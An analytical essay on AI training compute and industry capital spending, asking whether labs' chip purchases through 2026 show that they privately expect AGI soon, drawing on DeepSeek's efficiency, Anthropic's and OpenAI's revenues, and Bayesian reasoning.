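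DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, took less than a tenth as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B. Both were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but V3 used only about one-eleventh as many parameters for each token because it was divided into experts. That design accounts for nearly all of the saving. Meta chose the same general design for Behemoth but benefited much less from it.

V3 is less surprising when compared with GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and took six or seven times as much compute to train. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, which is near the bottom of the range of estimates, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sevenfold in that time. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat that rate. But much of the efficiency that seems unique to DeepSeek was available to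 anyone who knew the field well and started training at the end of 2024.

A lab can also use fewer chips through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The lab's own chip count then excludes the chips used to train the stronger model. Patel and colleagues remark that Western cloud companies can't overcome a shortage of good data by "copying the homework" of other models, which implies that some of their competitors can. How much DeepSeek gained from distillation isn't publicly known.

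Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek is probably further behind, because that average uses the best open-weight model from any company. On 4 November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33 on Artificial Analysis' index, the highest of any open-weight model, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

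The size of the gap depends heavily on the version of the index. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 36 and GPT-6 Astra 53, a difference of 17 points. On version 5, which has harder tests, the same unchanged models scored 23 and 57, a difference of 34. It would therefore be a mistake to read 27 points as a number of months, or to compare it with a gap from the summer.

DeepSeek's price advantage may be disappearing too. Willison reproduced a chart from the summer in which DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about $0.028 a task, while models of similar ability cost ten times as much. In November, V4.1 Flash cost $0.60 a task on the harder tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at its medium setting, cost $0.17 and scored 38, five points more than V4.1 Flash. Prices include profit margins and discounts, so they are only a rough measure of the computing a model needs. But this comparison suggests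 that a lab with a lot of chips can also build efficient models.

DeepSeek has shown that good methods can substitute for a large amount of computing power, at least for a lab that is following others, but not that they can keep a lab in the lead. A shortage of chips could explain why DeepSeek is behind the leading labs, but labs can fall behind for other reasons, as Meta did despite having plenty of chips.

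### When better models pay for more chips

Even a perfect correlation between compute and capability wouldn't prove that the compute came first. For example, two labs might start the year with 100,000 chips each. One discovers a better way to train its models, attracts more customers, and spends the extra revenue on another 100,000 chips. At the end of the year, the lab with twice as many chips has the better model, but it got ahead because of its training method, before it bought the new chips.

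Something like this happened to Anthropic in 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, its bill for cloud computing was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Demand for its models then grew extremely fast, especially for programming and for tasks that a model carries out by itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, and the large orders for computing power followed, as Epoch AI describes:

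- In April, Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave as a supplier.
- In May, it agreed to rent its share of the Colossus data centres, for more each year than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.
- Its total spending on compute was expected to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

Epoch AI says Anthropic was responding to demand for its models. Other AI companies also wanted more chips, and the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% during the year.

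Data helped make those models popular. Kan and colleagues say Anthropic has bought coding tasks for reinforcement learning more aggressively than any other lab, and that its engineers have been writing their own for over a year. Frontier labs will pay more than $5,000 for one decent task. But Anthropic had never been short of computing power by ordinary standards. It was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents before its revenue took off, and investors had helped pay for them. Chips helped produce the models, and revenue from the models paid for more chips, which should help with the next models.

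Revenue from capable models can pay for more chips, which makes it hard to learn much about the effect of chips by comparing labs, even when the compute figures are older than the models. The revenue from Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, can't have paid for chips that Anthropic was using in December 2025. But revenue from earlier Claude models could have, and the people and training data that made those models successful probably helped with Opus 5.5 too. Some of the apparent effect of the chips would then be due to the staff and the data.

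A firm may also buy chips because a competitor has made progress. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to invest, and Meta received its first 150,000 or so H100s that year. Two years later, Meta increased its spending after losing its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek. Anthropic's orders in the spring of 2026, by contrast, followed its own success. An outsider could not have told from the number of chips alone which firm was buying after a success and which after a failure.

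## Does heavy spending show that a firm knows AGI is near?

Outsiders can't tell from a chip count whether a firm is succeeding or failing, but they might still learn something from how much it spends. AI firms see their own models months before anyone else does. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a model that the public couldn't use. A firm that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres may therefore have seen something that convinced it AGI is close.

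The argument is strongest if the spending is very high, hard to reverse and more than the firm's present revenue can explain. A carmaker's ten-year guarantee is evidence that its cars last, because the repairs would cost a maker of unreliable cars much more. Likewise, a data centre is a sign of private knowledge only if it would be a bad purchase for a firm that is far from AGI.

The venture capitalist David Cahn (2025) argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only AGI could justify the data centres people were then discussing, which would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to him to be aiming for wider use of existing models. He thought Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were committing fully to AGI.

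Cahn thought the probability of AGI implied by the spending was moving away from the probability scientists would give, because spending was rising while prominent researchers were giving later dates. He didn't conclude that the builders had knowledge that others lacked. He also suspected that the rush could delay AGI by drawing students from PhD programmes into firms that favour short projects and a single method.

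One of his readers replied that AI agents well short of AGI could justify the spending. If they saved 1% of the world's $55 trillion wage bill and raised its $110 trillion output by 3%, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year. The percentages are guesses. AI firms would collect only part of the gain, but a quarter of it would be almost $1 trillion.

Some of the spending is also easier to reverse than it looks. SpaceX found a tenant for Colossus 1 when it no longer needed the whole site. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta owns only 20%, or about $8 billion, of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029, so other investors are taking much of the early risk.

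### How far a purchase should move an observer

Bayes' rule shows how much a chip purchase should change the estimated chance that a firm is close to AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 firms are close, so each firm has a 10% chance of being close before any news. If 90% of the close firms make a huge chip purchase, the chance that a buyer is close depends on how many of the 900 distant firms buy too.

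| Share of distant firms that buy | Close firms that buy | Distant firms that buy | Chance that a buyer is close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |

In the first row, the purchase is very weak evidence because nearly every firm makes it. In the second, it is stronger evidence, but the buyer is still probably not close to AGI.

If most distant firms buy, a refusal to buy is more informative than a purchase. In the first row, 10 close firms and 180 distant ones don't buy, so the chance that a non-buyer is close falls to about 5%. Outsiders would learn more from a frontier firm suddenly cancelling its orders than from one placing another. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald reports that this was because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

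Purchases by several firms are much stronger evidence than a purchase by one firm only if the firms decided independently. Suppose four firms buy chips, and each purchase is three times as likely if AGI is near for the whole industry as if it is not, as in the second row. Four independent purchases would raise the probability that AGI is near from 10% to 90%. But if three of the firms bought because the first one did, their purchases add very little, and the probability stays close to the 25% that one purchase would give.

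### Why would a distant firm buy?

One reason firms spend heavily is fear of falling behind. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had committed at least $600 billion through 2028 to its US business, including data centres and new staff. Mark Zuckerberg accepted that AI might be a bubble and said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. According to heise online's *Mark Zuckerberg considers "bursting of the AI bubble" possible*, he worried that superintelligence might come earlier than expected and that a company that wasn't ready would miss the most important new technology.

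This reasoning doesn't require a firm to think that superintelligence is likely to come early. Let p be the probability that it does, L the firm's loss if it comes early and the firm isn't ready, and W the money the firm wastes if it builds and superintelligence doesn't come early. Building is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × W

If W is $200 billion and L is $2 trillion (an invented figure), the firm should build whenever p is above about 9%. Its purchase would then show only that its managers put the probability above that level. Many people outside the industry would agree without having seen any secret models.

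Advertising gives Meta another reason to spend heavily. Its advertising revenue was $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *Meta-Aktie* (2026), a German guide for investors, reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, credited AI recommendations with increasing both that revenue and use of its apps. At that quarterly rate, a 5% increase in advertising revenue would be worth about $12.6 billion a year, whether or not Meta ever built AGI.

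Amazon, Google and Microsoft can rent their chips to other companies, so expecting customers to pay is reason enough to buy them. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be "more convenient", but that the opportunity was here now. He thought Amazon's cloud business could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's and Google's results. Executives may think that investors would rather hear about customers, so this is weak evidence of what they privately expect. But their stated reasons would be enough to explain buying a lot of chips.

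Firms also need more chips when people use existing models more. According to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier.

A firm that expects to need chips in three years may have to order them now, because competitors might take the supply if it waits until it is sure. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, partly to secure capacity and energy.

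Finally, chips attract researchers. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn thought this was clearly why Zuckerberg gave a specific number of chips in his 2024 video. Zuckerberg told The Verge that talking about general intelligence was important because "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems". Until 2022, Meta's vice president of AI had been Jerome Pesenti, who dismissed AGI as "technobabble", so Meta had to persuade researchers that it took AGI seriously. Recruitment explains the announcement better than it explains the purchase, but it gives a firm that is behind a reason to own more chips than it would otherwise need.

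For the three big cloud companies, 80% seems more believable than 30%. In 2025 Meta had no cloud business to fall back on, so its spending may reveal a little more about what its managers expect.

### How much can present demand explain?

These motives would justify some spending, but perhaps not this much. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times put it at $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Most of the difference is at Amazon, where Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). The four firms' forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion.

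Capital expenditure takes nearly all the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta produce. In the first nine months of 2026, the four firms received $498 billion from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the third quarter, only Microsoft had cash left over after capital expenditure. Amazon was short by $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion.

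It would be a mistake to compare a year's capital expenditure directly with a year's revenue, because the equipment lasts for several years. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres that last between seven and 40. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together expect to spend about $590 billion in 2026. If all three divide it as Alphabet does, and the data centres last 20 years on average, the yearly cost is:

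($590 billion × 65%) ÷ 6 + ($590 billion × 35%) ÷ 20 ≈ $74 billion

Their cloud businesses are growing fast enough to cover this. In the third quarter, revenue rose 103% at Google Cloud to $30.7 billion, 48% at Microsoft's Azure to $33.2 billion and 39% at Amazon Web Services to $46 billion. Together, the three brought in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. But that extra revenue must also pay for electricity, staff and a return to investors, and some of it doesn't come from AI. If servers became obsolete after three years instead of six, the yearly cost of the equipment would rise to about $138 billion, leaving very little for those other expenses.

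Present demand therefore seems to explain much of what the cloud companies spent in 2026, but their plans for 2027 depend on demand continuing to grow. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend $1 trillion that year. Bank of America estimates that the big cloud and internet companies will spend up to $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than they would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Jassy expects Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He could believe this ambitious sales forecast without believing that AGI is near.

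Some of the demand comes from AI labs that the cloud companies help to finance. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Amazon may need to believe only that Anthropic will pay its bills, which Anthropic has to do with money it earns or raises.

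The two leading independent labs are in very different positions. These are their figures for the third quarter of 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | $2.09 |

The revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the loss figures from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The two labs have historically calculated revenue differently, so the comparison is rough.

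OpenAI's figures are unaudited and unpublished, and come from unnamed people who described what the company told investors on 10 November. Anthropic's figures for the quarter and its revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 are probably unaudited too, because American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of more recent part-year figures. Auditors have presumably checked its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. The cloud companies' quarterly results are normally unaudited as well.

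Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current sales scaled up to a full year, also conflict. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, puts its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of both September and November. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better. At a $70 billion pace, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August together, slightly less than it earned in a typical two months that spring. The higher figure may include contracts that had not yet brought in any money.

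Anthropic's revenue now seems large enough to explain most, if not all, of its spending. It has promised at least $518 billion to six partners, which averages $52 billion a year over a decade, while its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. The New York Times counts agreements worth up to $807 billion, or $81 billion a year, but some of those are conditional.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 201% of its revenue, The Indian Express reported. To justify that spending, Anthropic only needed to expect that many more businesses would pay for Claude, though an outsider might have concluded that the company knew AGI was near. Many more businesses did pay, and by the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue.

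OpenAI is the better candidate for having private knowledge that AGI is near. It spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, sees its own unreleased models and exists to build AGI. But its revenue nearly tripled in a year, and a firm that expected another tripling would be willing to lose money for a while even without expecting AGI soon. Such a revenue forecast may already be too high, since EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

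### Belief and knowledge

A firm that misjudges its own sales a few months ahead can also misjudge when AGI will arrive. Its managers may sincerely expect AGI soon, bet the company on it, and still be wrong. The spending would then be good evidence of what they believe, but poor evidence that they are right. Zuckerberg said of the AI boom, "I think it's impossible to predict what will happen here," according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges possible AI bubble, defends Meta's aggressive investments* (2025).

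Past purchases suggest that firms often buy chips heavily when AGI isn't close. Meta could see its unreleased models when it was buying hundreds of thousands of H100s in 2024. The Llama 3 models it released that year were good but clearly not AGI, and Llama 4 was a failure the year after. Firms usually release new models within months, so outsiders soon get to test much of what the firms had seen. The models released since the chip orders of 2024 and 2025 still can't do many things that people can, so it does not seem that AGI, in the common sense of the term, convinced managers to place those orders.

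SpaceX is an even clearer case. Finance.ua reports that it plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, more than any of the four big spenders expected to spend in all of 2026. Yet in November its best model ranked last among those of the five leading American labs. Someone who measured closeness to AGI by planned spending would put the weakest of the five first. (SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic and Google, so it may not intend to use everything it builds.)

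The way firms raise money is evidence against their knowing that AGI is near. Suppose investors value a firm at $1.5 trillion, but its managers know it will soon have AGI and is worth $6 trillion. If the firm sells $100 billion of new shares, the buyers get about 6% of the company, which will be worth roughly $380 billion when the news comes out. Managers who knew this would try hard to borrow the money instead.

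If managers knew that AGI would soon make their companies far more valuable, selling shares now would mean selling part of those companies cheaply. Yet AI firms are selling shares on a huge scale. Meta aims to raise up to $95 billion in its largest ever share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought new shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, but nothing in the same months of 2026. This isn't strong evidence that managers don't know AGI is near, because a firm in a hurry may be unable to borrow enough.

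### A trillion-dollar bet?

Gary Marcus thinks the spending is a mistake. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that society was placing "truly massive bets around the premise that AGI is close", and put the total at a trillion dollars, according to R&D World. People who think the firms have secret knowledge conclude instead that AGI is near, but they share his assumption that the spending makes sense only if it is. If the spending can pay off without AGI, it doesn't show that AGI is close, and the firms may be right to spend even if AGI is decades away.

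Revenue growth is the best reply to both. Anthropic earned more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in its whole history up to the end of March. Its prospectus indicates that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900. These customers are paying for what Claude can already do, such as writing software, and most of them would presumably keep paying even if AGI never came.

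This reply has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the quarter, roughly an eighth of the four big spenders' capital expenditure, although much of the equipment this spending bought serves other customers. Anthropic's growth has also slowed, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter amounts to more than fourfold growth in a year, but no company can sustain that for long. Marcus's charge is therefore more persuasive about plans for 2027 and beyond than about data centres already full of paying customers.

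Investors don't seem to treat heavy spending as a sign that AGI is coming. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, erasing $500 billion of market value, while shares in Microsoft, which had positive cash flow, rose about 4% in after-hours trading. Chittum notes that investors were also worried about slow growth in Google's search business, so spending wasn't the only reason Alphabet's shares fell.

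If AI turns out to be a bubble, that won't show that AGI is far away. A firm can build too much, too early or with too much debt even when the technology works. Windows Central reported that Zuckerberg has mentioned companies that overbuilt and collapsed but left valuable assets behind. If an AI firm collapsed this way, a lab with a better training method could buy the firm's data centres cheaply and use them to build more capable models.
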